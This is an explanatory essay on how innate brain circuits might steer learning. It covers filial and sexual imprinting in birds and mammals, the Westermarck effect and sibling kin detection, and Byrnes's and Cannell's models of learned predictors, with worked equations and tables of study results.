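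In another of Wood's experiments, each chick grew up with one rotating object whose two sides differed in shape and colour. The chicks still learned to perceive shape separately from colour. This is hard to explain if a chick only stores a picture of what it has seen.

In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) tested whether a general-purpose learning system could do the same. They built a virtual copy of the chamber and collected 80,000 images from the viewpoint of a simulated chick moving around in it. They trained transformers, a type of artificial neural network, on these images to give similar representations to images that occurred close together in time. Before training, the networks grouped objects by colour, but afterwards they grouped even unfamiliar objects by shape. The networks failed to learn this when the researchers limited where the simulated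 chick could look or move.

This shows that a chick's experience contains enough information to learn about shape, but not that chicks learn it this way, since they could inherit some of the ability. Either way, imprinting doesn't have to work on raw signals from the retina, because the chick's brain is building a more useful description of objects at the same time.

### Byrnes's algorithm

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes turns imprinting into an algorithm that fits his theory of the brain. He considers it plausible but says that he hasn't read the literature deeply enough to know if it's correct. It has four steps:

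1. An innate circuit in the brainstem's visual area looks for anything roughly like a mother. It can't be very discerning, since goslings will imprint on boots and boxes.
2. During the sensitive period, which he puts at 13–16 hours after hatching, the circuit sends a training signal whenever it finds such an object. A learned predictor adjusts its connections so that whatever the gosling is seeing will produce a high "mother" score.
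3. After the sensitive period, the predictor stops changing.
4. Another innate circuit uses the score to reward the gosling for being close to the object and looking at it, and for planning to get close to it.

Byrnes gives no equations, but a simple version is easy to write down. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if visual feature *i* is in view and 0 if it isn't, and let *w*ᵢ be the strength of that feature's connection to the predictor. The "mother" score is

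*m* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Let *d* be 1 when the crude detector fires and 0 when it doesn't. During the sensitive period, each connection changes by

Δ*w*ᵢ = *η*(*d* − *m*)*x*ᵢ,

where *η* is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Afterwards, Δ*w*ᵢ = 0. If *c* measures how close the gosling is to what it sees, the reward is *r* = *m* × *c*.

Suppose a gosling's mother has grey feathers and a notch in her bill, and she stands on grass. The connections start at zero. When she is in view, the detector fires and the connections from feathers, notch and grass grow stronger. When the gosling sees only grass, the detector does not fire and the connection from grass weakens. Eventually, feathers and notch each have a strength of 0.5 and grass has 0. The mother then scores 1, and a grey goose without the notch scores 0.5.

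A second gosling hatches in an incubator and sees a laced leather boot crossing the grass. The detector fires at the boot too, so this gosling goes through the same process with different features.

| In view after the sensitive period | Score for the gosling that saw its mother | Score for the gosling that saw a boot |
|---|---|---|
| Its mother | 1 | 0 |
| Another goose | 0.5 | 0 |
| The boot | 0 | 1 |
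| A boot without laces | 0 | 0.5 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 |

If the second gosling's mother turns up a day later, the detector fires in response to her, but the predictor no longer learns from the detector's signal. The gosling gets no reward for approaching her and keeps following the boot.

The algorithm avoids the address problem because the genome only has to connect a visual area to the predictor, and the predictor to the reward circuit. It doesn't have to specify which neurons will represent the mother. The predictor's output has a neural address from the start, even though what it responds to depends on the gosling's experience.

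Some of the evidence fits this quite well. The IMM is in a predictable place and is necessary for the learned preference. The sight of an object can be rewarding without the IMM, so an innate signal for "something worth approaching" probably exists outside the learning system. A crude detector would be enough to produce this signal. Ducklings, for example, approached objects larger than a matchbox and pecked at smaller ones. The signal can't be the preference for heads and necks, which appears too late and doesn't respond to boxes.

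The third step is wrong if we take it literally, since chicks can change their preference after the sensitive period. Bateson's account of two systems seems more accurate. The predictor also may not need a training signal. Chicks come to prefer objects that resemble the walls of the pen they grew up in, which suggests that long exposure alone may be enough. The algorithm could allow for this if its detector sometimes fired at walls, but then it would be hard to say what the detector detects.

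### A learned concept or a set of visual features

The boot example supports Turner's complaint that imprinting starts from things a bird can see directly. The algorithm scores an object by how closely it resembles something the gosling saw earlier, and the boot is a perfect match. Nothing in the algorithm represents being a mother. If the genome had located that concept, a gosling that followed a boot would be making a mistake about which object was its mother, and better information might correct it.

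Birds may learn relations between objects as well as visual features. McCabe describes an experiment in which ducklings spent about half an hour with two objects of either the same shape or different shapes. The researchers then offered them two new pairs, one matching and one not. Ducklings that had imprinted on a matching pair preferred the new matching pair, and the others preferred the pair that differed. The result was the same with colours. None of the new objects had the old shapes, so the ducklings must have responded to the relation between the two objects. A fairly simple visual process might detect that relation, since two identical shapes make a repeating pattern. Even so, the ducklings learned which relation to prefer from the objects they saw, rather than inheriting that preference.

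Imprinting shows that a genome can aim a drive at a pattern the brain learns, even a somewhat abstract one. It works because the first large moving thing a gosling sees is nearly always its mother, not because the genome specifies the pattern by its meaning. Building a drive for rank the same way would require an innate signal that accompanied high standing about as reliably, and a predictor that could use what a person knows about other people as well as what they look like.

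## Sexual imprinting and the recognition of kin

In sexual imprinting, an animal learns what a partner should look like long before it has any interest in partners. It usually learns this from the animals that raise it, whose features later influence which animals it courts. A gosling, by contrast, follows its mother soon after learning what she looks like. Gómez-Llano, Navarro-López and Gilman report sexual imprinting in more than 100 species of birds and in some insects, spiders, fish and mammals.

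### Zebra finches with foster parents

In *The Influence of Early Experience Upon the Development of Social Behavior*, Immelmann describes placing zebra finch eggs or hatchlings in the nests of Bengalese finches, and Bengalese young in zebra finch nests. Once the young could look after themselves, he kept them alone until they matured. He then gave the males 12 half-hour choices between females of the two species. All 68 zebra finches and 17 Bengalese finches preferred the species that had raised them. Females of a male's own species often approached him, while females of the species that had raised him mostly tried to get away, so the males weren't just responding to encouragement.

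Four more zebra finches raised by Bengalese foster parents lived with one female of each species after they became independent. They first courted at 61 to 67 days old, and only the Bengalese female. To find out when males learn the preference, Immelmann let zebra finch parents start raising their own chicks and then moved the chicks to Bengalese foster parents. Chicks he moved before day 15 later courted Bengalese females, while those he moved after day 20 courted only zebra finches. Some males had therefore learned which species to court about 40 days before they first courted.

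The delay rules out the simplest kind of reward learning, because a nestling can't learn which birds are rewarding to court by courting them. Something else must identify the right birds while the chick is still in the nest, and parental care probably does. Zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches imprint on their foster parents even when they share the nest with siblings of their own species. According to *In humans, only attractive females fulfil their sexually imprinted preferences*, Immelmann took this to mean that imprinting requires an unusually strong emotional attachment, such as the one a chick forms to the birds that care for it.

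Byrnes's imprinting algorithm, in which the reward was the learned score *m* times the closeness *c*, needs only one more term to allow for the delay. Let *a* be 0 before sexual maturity and 1 afterwards. The reward is then

*r* = *a* × *m* × *c*.

The predictor can finish learning while *a* is still 0, when the score has no effect on courtship. The genome also has to specify when the courtship circuit switches on, which it doesn't need to do for filial imprinting.

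### Learning first, consolidation later

Immelmann thought that nothing could change a male's preference after about day 40. He forced 14 foster-raised male zebra finches to pair with females of their own species in soundproof rooms, where they couldn't see or hear a Bengalese finch. Most eventually accepted the female and raised young with her. But even after almost four years and up to nine broods, the males chose Bengalese females when they had the chance.

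These males had already courted Bengalese females in Immelmann's first round of tests, which probably helped to fix the preference whose permanence he was trying to measure. *Stabilization of Sexual Preferences by Sexual Experience in Male Zebra Finches* (Bischof and Clayton, 1991) discusses later experiments in which foster-raised males met no females between day 40 and adulthood. Several months with a zebra finch female could then change their preference. But if the males first had two 20-minute meetings with females of both species, more than half kept their preference for Bengalese finches.

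One hypothesis based on these experiments is that sexual imprinting has two stages. A young male first learns what his parents look like. His first courtship then stabilises his preference for that appearance if the female resembles his parents. If she doesn't, a new preference can partly or completely replace the old one.

Bischof and Clayton tested this by varying the order in which males met females. After spending days 40 to 100 alone, each male lived for a week with a female of one species and then for a week with a female of the other. The researchers later offered him unfamiliar females of both species and measured the share of his song that he directed at the zebra finch. Males with Bengalese foster parents averaged 0.15 if they had lived with a Bengalese female first, and 0.48 if they had lived with a zebra finch first. The ten males in the second group were divided, with four preferring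 zebra finches, four preferring Bengalese finches and two showing no clear preference.

The long isolation may have given the first female more influence than she would have in a normal flock. Other social experience also matters. Bischof and Clayton compared brothers and found that the one that begged more from his foster parents, and got more food from them, developed the stronger preference for Bengalese females. This supports the idea that chicks use care to identify which birds to learn from, although a chick that already paid more attention to its parents might also have begged more. Oetting and Bischof report in *Sexual imprinting in female zebra finches* that females also go through two stages.

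Males that grew up with zebra finch parents scored at least 0.96 on average whichever female they lived with first. Immelmann had also noticed that zebra finches learn to prefer their own species more readily than another, and he took this as evidence of an unlearned preference. *Behavioural Differences Between Zebrafinch and Bengalese Finch (Foster) Parents Raising Zebrafinch Offspring* points out that his explanation depends on zebra finch and Bengalese finch parents treating the chicks the same way. If zebra finch parents interact more with their young, the chicks could learn more from them without any inborn preference.

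Sexual imprinting may be hard to undo because it removes connections between neurons. In *ZENK expression in a restricted forebrain area correlates negatively with preference*, Huchzermeyer, Husemann and colleagues describe an irreversible loss, in two forebrain areas, of dendritic spines, the small bumps where neurons receive signals from other neurons.

*Heritability of and Early Environment Effects on Variation in Mating Preferences* reports that imprinting can give birds a preference for another species, a different colour form or even an artificial ornament. But it doesn't seem to determine every detail of a finch's taste. The Max Planck Society's *Fathers are no role models* (2010) describes a study of more than 350 zebra finches in which neither genes nor early rearing determined what type of male a female preferred within her own species.

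### Sheep and goats exchanged at birth

Mammals can also learn sexual preferences from a foster mother. In *Mothers determine sexual preferences*, Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues (1998) had goats raise lambs and sheep raise kids (21 lambs and 18 kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*). The fostered animals grew up in mixed flocks, where they could see and play with their own species from birth. Sheep and goats raised by their own mothers in the same flocks later preferred their own species, so living among both species didn't by itself cause the fostered animals' preferences.

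The foster-raised males almost always chose to socialise and mate with females of their foster mother's species, and they preferred photographs of that species' faces. Kendrick's lecture about the experiment, *Is having a good parent more important than having good genes?* (2002), adds that having a sibling of their own species did not weaken the preference, and having one of the foster species did not strengthen it. The males would still mate with their own species, especially if they had no choice. Kids with sheep mothers played and groomed less than other kids, but they climbed, called and browsed on shrubs like other goats.

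Foster mothers influenced females less than males, and for less time. When the animals lived for three years with only their own species, the males' preferences hardly changed. The females switched to mating exclusively with their own species within one to two years, although they kept some social interest in the foster species. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001), a follow-up by Kendrick's group, suggests that sex hormones acting on the brain before or soon after birth cause the difference. Castrating males within two days of birth only slightly reduced their social preference for the foster species, so the hormones would mostly have to act before then.

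### Weak evidence in humans

Researchers can't swap human babies between families to see how it affects their later choice of partner, so they mostly look for resemblances between people's partners and their parents. Kendrick describes an early study that found no consistent tendency for men to choose partners they considered similar to their mothers. Later studies by David Perrett's group found correlations with the age, hair colour and eye colour of the opposite-sex parent. These correlations are hard to interpret because children also inherit their parents' genes and usually grow up among people who look like them. Adopted children would provide a better test, and in 2002 Perrett's group was looking for adoptive families.

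The study that cites Immelmann on attachment makes the stronger claim that both men and women imprint on their opposite-sex parent's eye colour unless that parent seemed cold and unjustly punitive. But only attractive women tended to have partners who matched the preference. This may be because attractive women have more choice, though the more exceptions a theory needs, the less a match between partner and parent supports it. Gómez-Llano and colleagues say only that humans "possibly" imprint sexually.

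### When early closeness produces aversion

Early experience can also make an animal avoid what it grew up with. In *Developmental Social Environment Imprints Female Preference for Male Song in Mice*, researchers exchanged pups between two laboratory strains, and the females later preferred the songs of males unlike the father that raised them. Females that grew up without a father had no preference.

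In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that something similar happens to people. He thought that children who grow up in close contact feel little sexual attraction to each other as adults. Such an aversion would be useful because the children of close relatives have a higher risk of inherited disease. But it would depend on growing up together, so unrelated people who were raised together should feel it too.

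Researchers have tested this on two groups of unrelated children. On Israeli kibbutzim (collective farms), children of similar ages grew up together in peer groups. Of nearly 3,000 marriages among people from kibbutzim, only 14 were between members of the same peer group, and none of those couples had grown up together throughout their first six years. In Taiwanese "minor marriages", a family adopted a young girl and raised her with the son she would later marry. These couples had fewer children than other couples and divorced and had affairs more often. Families encouraged these marriages, so a taboo is unlikely to explain these differences.

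Marriage records measure attraction only indirectly. The count of fourteen marriages means little without an estimate of how many to expect, because a peer group contains only a small fraction of the people someone could marry, and many women marry men a few years older. In Taiwan, adopted girls might have been unhappy or unhealthy because their new families treated them badly. *Adoption Does Not Increase the Risk of Mortality among Taiwanese Girls* found that they died no more often than daughters living with their biological parents. This makes severe neglect less likely, though a girl could still have resented the family that made her marry its son.

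### Two cues and one estimate

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, asked people about their own siblings instead of relying on marriage records. They wanted to explain both why people avoid sex with their siblings and why they make sacrifices for them. They propose that the brain computes a "kinship index" for each familiar person, an estimate of how closely related that person is. This estimate then affects altruism and sexual aversion separately.

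Nobody can see genetic relatedness, so the estimate has to come from cues. Lieberman and colleagues argue that the brain can't learn from scratch which cues to use, because it would need to know who its relatives are in order to check which cues pick them out. Natural selection must therefore have supplied the most important ones. They propose two:

- **Seeing one's mother care for a newborn.** Among our ancestors, that baby was almost certainly a sibling. Only older siblings can use this cue, since younger ones weren't alive when the older ones were babies.
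- **Years of living together while growing up.** Parents kept their children near them, so siblings usually spent more time together than other children did.

The first cue is more reliable, so the second should matter mainly when the first is missing. Lieberman and colleagues don't give a formula, but a simple version shows how the model works. Let *M*ᵢ be 1 if someone saw their mother care for person *i* as a newborn and 0 otherwise, and let *y*ᵢ be the number of years they lived together before adulthood. The kinship index is

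*K*ᵢ = 1 if *M*ᵢ = 1,

*K*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ/16, up to a maximum of 1, if *M*ᵢ = 0.

The 16 comes from their data, in which 14–18 years of living together had about the same effect as the first cue.

More than 600 people, mostly young adults, took part in the studies. In one questionnaire, participants reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. In others, they reported how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling and how wrong they thought sex or marriage between a brother and sister was. The table gives the correlation between years of living together and each measure, with the number of sibling pairs or people in brackets.

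| Measure | Without the newborn cue | With the newborn cue |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.41 (185) | 0.05 (102) |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 (47) | −0.01 (27) |
| Disgust, as a ranking | 0.33 (114) | −0.10 (129) |
| Disgust, as a rating (men only) | 0.24 (156) | −0.18 (90) |

Living together longer was associated with more altruism and more aversion, but only among people without the newborn cue. Lieberman and colleagues argue that if each cue affected the motives directly, their effects would add up, and years together would matter with or without the newborn cue. They take the pattern as evidence that the brain first combines the cues into one estimate. The newborn cue also predicted altruism towards younger siblings after controlling for years together (a correlation of 0.22), while years together predicted almost nothing after controlling for the newborn cue (0.04).

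These results call for some caution. Lieberman and colleagues inferred, rather than directly measured, that people had watched their mother care for a baby. They counted this cue as present if the siblings had lived together since the younger one's birth and the older one was certain that they had the same biological mother. In these families, the number of years together should depend mostly on the age gap, so it may vary less than in the other group, which would weaken the correlations. The difference between the two columns for moral opposition was also not statistically significant when the researchers tested it as an interaction between the cues.

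Years spent living with an opposite-sex sibling predicted moral opposition to incest, but years with a same-sex sibling did not. This is their best evidence that the results aren't explained by something else about the family, such as a stable or religious home, which should have had the same effect in both cases. However, *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found roughly the reverse: living with a same-sex sibling predicted disgust and moral judgement, while living with an opposite-sex sibling didn't show the same pattern. The researchers said they had too little data to explain this.

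The results on altruism have some independent support. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* found that living together influenced relations between siblings more than genetic relatedness did. It's less clear whether the timing matters. Lieberman and colleagues found that total years together generally predicted people's responses better than the age at which they started living together, which counts against a sensitive period in early childhood. But the two measures are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, predicted that among men without the newborn cue, those within about three years of their sister's age would feel more aversion. The data matched this prediction, which Luo took as support for a sensitive period.

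### Separated, adopted and documented siblings

Suppose a brother and sister grow up in different homes and first meet at 30. They have no newborn cue and no years together, so *K* = 0 and the model predicts no special tendency to help or avoid each other. Stories of attraction between reunited relatives fit this prediction, but people who felt nothing unusual have less reason to report their experience.

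Suppose that the sister was six when her brother was born, and that she watched their mother care for him for a year before he went to live elsewhere. For her, *K* = 1. He has only one year with her and no newborn cue, so for him *K* is about 0.06. Although they are equally related, the model predicts that she will feel like his sister but he won't feel like her brother. This would be a good test of the model, because anyone who relied on the concept of a sibling would treat the relationship as the same in both directions.

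Adopted siblings are the opposite case. A girl who lives for 14 years with an older adopted brother has *K* = 0.88 for him, although she knows they aren't related. Lieberman and colleagues had data on 22 sibling pairs of roughly this kind, in which the older sibling was adopted or a stepsibling. Years together correlated with altruism at 0.38, and with men's disgust at 0.47 in a sample of 16 pairs. The samples are tiny, but both correlations are in the direction the model predicts. A newborn adopted baby is a harder case, because an older child would see her mother caring for it. The questionnaire would record the newborn cue as absent, but a circuit that responded only to the sight of a mother with a baby would register it as present.

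The clearest case for separating the cues from the concept is a sibling known only from documents. If a birth certificate reveals that a colleague is someone's half-sister, the kinship index stays at 0 because reading a certificate isn't one of the cues. Most people would probably still drop any thought of dating her, and some would start treating her as family. Lieberman and colleagues argue that the cues override beliefs when the two conflict, but their evidence supports this better for aversion than for altruism. Among people with older siblings, beliefs about relatedness didn't predict any measure of sexual aversion once the researchers controlled for years together. Those beliefs did predict altruism, with a correlation of 0.29, while years together had only a marginal effect (0.12) after controlling for beliefs.

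People also judge incest between relatives they have only read about. *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* asked people which of two cases of inbreeding they would avoid, and their choices differed little whether or not the cases involved them. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't reveal the mechanism or exclude a role for cultural norms. Some motives therefore probably respond to the learned concept of a sibling, but people could have acquired them from family rules, reasoning or experience with siblings they grew up with.

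### What the genome would have to supply

"Sibling" is an abstract relation because it depends on who two people's parents are, not on what they look like. If Lieberman and colleagues are right, the genome can make people care about their siblings without specifying the concept. It needs circuits that register two cues, a rule for combining them and a way to attach the resulting estimate to whichever people the brain has learned to recognise. Turner would say that this attaches feelings to particular individuals rather than to the concept of family. The separated and adopted siblings show that he would be right, although the difference would go unnoticed in most families.

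Such a system still needs access to the learned world model. To count the years someone has lived with a brother, the brain has to recognise him as the same person at 4 and at 14. The newborn cue is even more demanding, because a circuit has to respond to one's own mother with a baby, and nobody is born knowing what their mother looks like. Lieberman and colleagues call this part of their model "monitoring circuitry", but they don't explain how an inherited circuit could get the information it needs from what the child has learned.

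## Learned predictors trained by innate signals

An inherited circuit could use what a child has learned about her family if something turned that knowledge into a signal the circuit already responds to. Byrnes thinks learned predictors do this, and he uses them to explain how a gosling learns to recognise its mother. Marblestone explains in Asterisk that on this theory the brain may have hundreds or thousands of predictors, each predicting a different innate signal, such as goosebumps, crying or the urge to run from a predator.

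### How a predictor takes over a reaction

Byrnes illustrates the mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* with the fear of spiders, which begins with the brainstem's crude detector for things that skitter. It works roughly like this:

1. A spider runs across a basement floor. The detector fires, and an innate circuit makes the heart beat faster.
2. The predictor receives connections from a large part of the world model, but it gave no warning this time. The difference between its output and what happened is an error signal, which strengthens the connections from whatever patterns were active just beforehand, such as "spider", "floor" and "basement".
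3. Floors usually come without spiders, so over time the connection from "floor" weakens again while the one from "spider" keeps growing.
4. Somebody says that there is a spider behind the chair. The words activate the concept and the predictor's output rises. This output goes to the same innate circuit, so the heart speeds up even though the detector hasn't fired.

The innate circuit receives only a forecast of its own next reaction, and no information about what a spider is. The forecast arrives through a connection that develops in a predictable position.

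A fixed detector works from birth, whereas a predictor has to learn from bad experiences. But a predictor can learn cues that none of the animal's ancestors ever met. Byrnes gives the example of someone who keeps hitting his head in a particular cave and starts to flinch as he walks in. A predictor also learns faster than a system that has only rewards to go on, because the innate signal shows what the output should have been, while a reward signal shows only that something went well or badly.

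These predictors forecast only a fraction of a second ahead. In *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes proposes that adding a feedback loop lets a predictor make longer-range forecasts, such as "I'm likely to eat in the next 10 minutes". He connects this to temporal-difference learning, in which each prediction is trained partly on the next one.

The same mechanism could extend reactions other than fear. Marblestone describes Byrnes's theory of laughter, in which an innate circuit triggers laughing when there are mild signs of danger but no other reason to think the situation is serious. Tickling or peekaboo is enough to trigger it in a baby. A predictor trained on this signal could gradually learn to recognize the same mixture of threat and safety in more abstract situations, so that an adult laughs at an awkward remark. Experiments on tickled rats have found circuits for laughter,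 but they don't show that people come to laugh at jokes in this way.

### Which thought gets the credit

Byrnes argues that innate circuits must also influence what the cortex is doing when a predictor learns. In his example, a man is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs by at the edge of his vision. If the error signal strengthened the connections from whatever he was thinking about, his heart would race the next time he thought of Taylor Swift.

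He thinks they do so partly through involuntary attention. When the detector fires, the man's eyes and head turn towards the spider and his attention moves to what he is seeing. Some of the visual areas he was using for the daydream had more or less disconnected from his eyes, and now they have to interpret the scene in front of him, including the spider. The daydream is gone by the time the predictor learns. The new thought can still include some context, so he might also become uneasy about that corner of the room.

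Innate circuits may also control how fast a predictor learns. Byrnes proposes that the learning rate drops to zero, or nearly zero, while someone is imagining or remembering. The predictor still responds to an imagined spider, which is why thinking about one can be unpleasant, but its connections stay the same. We can add this to the earlier rule for imprinting by including a switch, *g*, which is 1 when learning is on and 0 when it is off. If *d* is the innate signal, *m* the predictor's output and *x*ᵢ the activity of input *i*, then each connection changes by

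Δ*w*ᵢ = *gη*(*d* − *m*)*x*ᵢ,

where *η* is the learning rate. Without the switch, every spider that somebody only imagined would count as a spider that failed to set off the detector, and the fear would slowly disappear.

There is some evidence that brains switch learning on and off like this. Marblestone points to songbirds, in which certain dopamine neurons signal how closely a young bird's note matches the song it is copying. When the bird sings to a potential mate instead of practising alone, the same circuits suppress the error signals and the song does not change.

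But a study of human fear counts against a learning rate of zero during imagination. Reddan, Wager and Schiller (2018) paired a sound with electric shocks and then had some people imagine the sound without any shock. This reduced their fear about as much as hearing the sound without shocks did. Byrnes could reply that the rule differs between predictors, but then he would need to say which ones keep learning and why. He also says he doesn't know the physical mechanism, though he suspects that the chemical acetylcholine is involved in attention and perhaps in the learning rate.

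### Learning to enjoy praise without a face

A small calculation shows why the switch matters for praise. Suppose a predictor has two inputs from a girl's world model. Let *x*₁ be 1 when a face is present, and let *x*₂ be 1 when her understanding of the situation includes "she is pleased with me". The output is

*m* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂.

An innate circuit supplies the label *d*, which is 1 when it detects a smiling face and 0 otherwise. Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1.

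The girl's mother is pleased with her and smiles. The output is 0 and the error is 1, so each weight rises by 0.1. Next time the output is 0.2 and the error is 0.8, so each weight rises by 0.08. Every trial removes a fifth of the remaining error, which means that after *n* trials

*m* = 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

After 10 trials the output is about 0.89 and each weight is about 0.45. A note of praise from her mother, with no face in sight, would produce an output of 0.45, half the response to a pleased face. But a bored stranger's face would also produce 0.45, because the two inputs have always occurred together.

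Neutral faces make the two weights differ. Each neutral face has the label 0, which reduces the weight on "face present" by a tenth and leaves the other weight unchanged. When her mother next smiles, the output is too low, so both weights rise. The table shows what happens if neutral and pleased faces alternate in blocks of ten.

| Experience so far | Weight on "face present" | Weight on "she is pleased with me" |
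|---|---|---|
| 10 pleased faces | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Then 10 neutral faces | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Then 10 pleased faces | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Then four more rounds of 10 neutral and 10 pleased faces | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Then 10 notes of praise, with learning on | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Or 10 notes of praise, with learning off | 0.08 | 0.91 |

By the fourth row, the girl would enjoy a note almost as much as a smile. But if the predictor keeps learning while she reads, she would gradually stop enjoying notes. Each note comes without a smile, so it is labeled 0 and reduces the concept's weight by a tenth.

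If pleased faces, neutral faces and notes kept arriving equally often, both weights would end up near one third. A more powerful predictor would do even worse, because it could learn that the label is 1 only when both inputs are present, and then it would not respond to a note at all.

An innate circuit can prevent this by setting *g* to 0 whenever there is no face. This requires two innate detectors, one for faces to switch learning on and one for smiles to supply the label. Byrnes's example, in which learning is on whenever someone attends to what they see, wouldn't be enough, because the girl also attends to what she sees when she reads a note.

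Byrnes also describes a "defer-to-predictor mode", which would protect the concept differently. In this mode the predictor's output triggers the reaction, which then serves as the label, so *d* equals *m*, the error is zero and the predictor doesn't change. The innate circuit would have to defer to the predictor for notes but not for neutral faces.

With either mechanism, the girl could still stop enjoying notes she discovered were forged. She would no longer believe her mother was pleased, so *x*₂ would be 0 even though its weight hadn't changed.

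The label can come from a child's emotional state rather than straight from a detector. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes sketches how a small child might lose her fear of a stranger. Innate detectors signal that an adult is present, which frightens her unless her predictors forecast comfort or safety, as they do with adults she knows well. They forecast nothing in particular for a stranger, so she is frightened, and they learn to forecast fear when she sees him. If he stays for a while, plays with her and does nothing alarming, other innate circuits calm her down. Her calmer state becomes the new label, so she is less frightened the next time he visits. Byrnes offers this sketch as practice in thinking about such algorithms, not as a claim about how children work.

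### When the cue competes with the concept

The calculation leaves out the smile itself, which the girl's world model would certainly include as an input. If "smile" and "she is pleased with me" always occur together, they share the weight equally, and a note produces only half the response. Further training can't take weight away from "smile", because the label comes from a smile detector and even a fake smile never has the label 0. A predictor trained on a cue learns to predict that cue, so a concept gains weight only by improving the prediction.

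Timing could help the predictor learn the concept rather than the shape of a smile. The predictor has to respond slightly before the innate signal arrives, and the girl may realise that her mother is about to be pleased before the smile appears. The genome could also connect the predictor mainly to regions of cortex that represent people and situations, and only weakly to those that represent the shapes of mouths.

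Using several cues would help too. Suppose that smiles, warm voices, hugs and so on can each produce the label, and that *k* such cues occur equally often but on separate occasions. The concept is present every time. Whenever a cue's weight rises, the concept's weight rises by the same amount, so the concept ends up with as much weight as all the cues together. Since the concept's weight and any single cue's weight must add up to 1, the concept gets

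*k*/(*k* + 1).

That is 0.5 with one cue and 0.8 with four. This may be a reason for the brain to have many crude detectors for the same thing. Byrnes thinks innate detectors for the sight, sound, touch and smell of other people activate a single signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem, which he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). A predictor trained on that signal could then trigger it when the other person isn't there.

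### Proxy matching

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, developed a similar idea called correlation-guided proxy matching. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, he divides the brain into an "oldbrain", roughly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and a "newbrain" that learns. The oldbrain has simple innate versions of some concepts. Newbrain circuits start out nearly random and grow more complex, so early on one of them may closely resemble the innate version. Because the two fire at the same times, the innate circuit can identify the learned one by this correlation and connect to it. The connection remains as the learned circuit improves.

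Because the match happens early, the innate version of a concept doesn't have to resemble the adult version. But the match has to happen during a particular period of development, and the animal's experience during that period has to be fairly normal. Cannell thinks this is why imprinting goes wrong when a chick hatches among the wrong objects.

Byrnes calls the proposal "very much on the right track" in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*. He and Cannell disagree about some details, including where the innate detector is. Cannell wondered why it couldn't be in the amygdala, next to the circuit that learns. Byrnes answered that visual signals reach the amygdala through at least one stage with random local wiring. A learning circuit can handle this because it can learn what each input represents, but a fixed detector needs each input to represent the same thing in everyone.

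Cannell also questioned whether a learner can become much better than the crude detector that labels its examples. He gave the example of training a program to recognise cats using labels from a bad cat detector. Random labelling mistakes mostly cancel out over many examples, but if the detector always mistakes foxes for cats, the program will learn to do the same. Cannell suspects that the cortex's general knowledge helps, because a learned detector can reject things that are unlike the examples it trained on. It would then reject foxes that appear later in life, but not if foxes were among the original examples.

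Cannell uses proxy matching to explain lust, fear, anger, jealousy and love, but he thinks people pursue wealth and status mainly because these give them more options, which children learn very early. Byrnes strongly disagrees about status.

### Ordinary reinforcement as an alternative

Turner and Pope prefer a simpler explanation, in which innate cues produce reward and reinforcement teaches the brain to value concepts that predict those cues. A smile is rewarding, so a child repeats whatever led to it. The concept "she is pleased with me" helps predict smiles, so the child's brain learns it and comes to value it. The genome doesn't need a special circuit to connect the concept to an innate reaction.

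This is closer to Byrnes's view than it may seem. Standard reinforcement learning systems also learn to predict reward, and Byrnes thinks one of the brain's predictors does this. The two views differ on whether the brain also needs predictors for particular reactions, such as laughing and flinching. The three accounts should predict different results in at least some experiments.

| Test | Ordinary reinforcement | Byrnes's predictors | Proxy matching |
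|---|---|---|---|
| Does the concept trigger a specific bodily reaction that was never rewarded? | Not from reward alone | Yes | Yes |
| If researchers switch off the innate detector in an adult, does the concept stay motivating? | It should fade | Only if learning is off when the cue is absent | Yes |
| If a new concept starts to accompany the cue in adulthood, does it become motivating? | Yes | Yes, unless that predictor has stopped learning | Not easily |

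These predictions are rough because each account has several versions. The first test is probably the easiest to run but the least useful for explaining why people want rank, since wanting it may require only a general reward signal.

The second test would be more informative. In principle, researchers could raise animals normally, silence the detector's neurons with light in adulthood, and see whether a learned social goal loses its appeal.

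The third would be hard to interpret in people. Someone who learns Portuguese at 40 can enjoy a compliment in Portuguese, but the new words may just activate the concept of praise he has had since childhood.

### Monkeys, snakes and flowers

Michael Cook and Susan Mineka's experiments on rhesus monkeys are the best-known evidence that innate circuits influence what an animal learns to fear. Monkeys raised in laboratories typically aren't very afraid of snakes, but they can become afraid by watching another monkey react fearfully to one. In experiments reported in 1990, Cook and Mineka showed monkeys edited videotapes. Some monkeys saw another monkey react with terror to a toy snake and stay calm near artificial flowers, while others saw the reactions swapped. The first group became afraid of snakes, but the second group did not become afraid of either object.

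To check whether the flowers were simply harder to notice or remember, the researchers used the same videotaped snakes and flowers as signals in a task with food rewards. Monkeys learned the task about equally quickly with either, so the difference seems to be specific to fear.

We can describe this result by giving each input its own learning rate. If the rate is 0.1 for a snake and 0.01 for a flower, then after ten frightening films the predictor's response is about 0.65 for snakes and 0.10 for flowers. The innate signal would be the same in both cases, presumably a reaction to the sight of a terrified monkey.

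This result fits the general idea of learned predictors, but not the simplest version of the spider example, in which the detector sets off the fear. If monkeys had such a detector for snakes, those raised in laboratories should have feared snakes from the start. An innate snake detector may instead direct a monkey's attention to snakes and help it learn faster, while another monkey's terror supplies the training signal.

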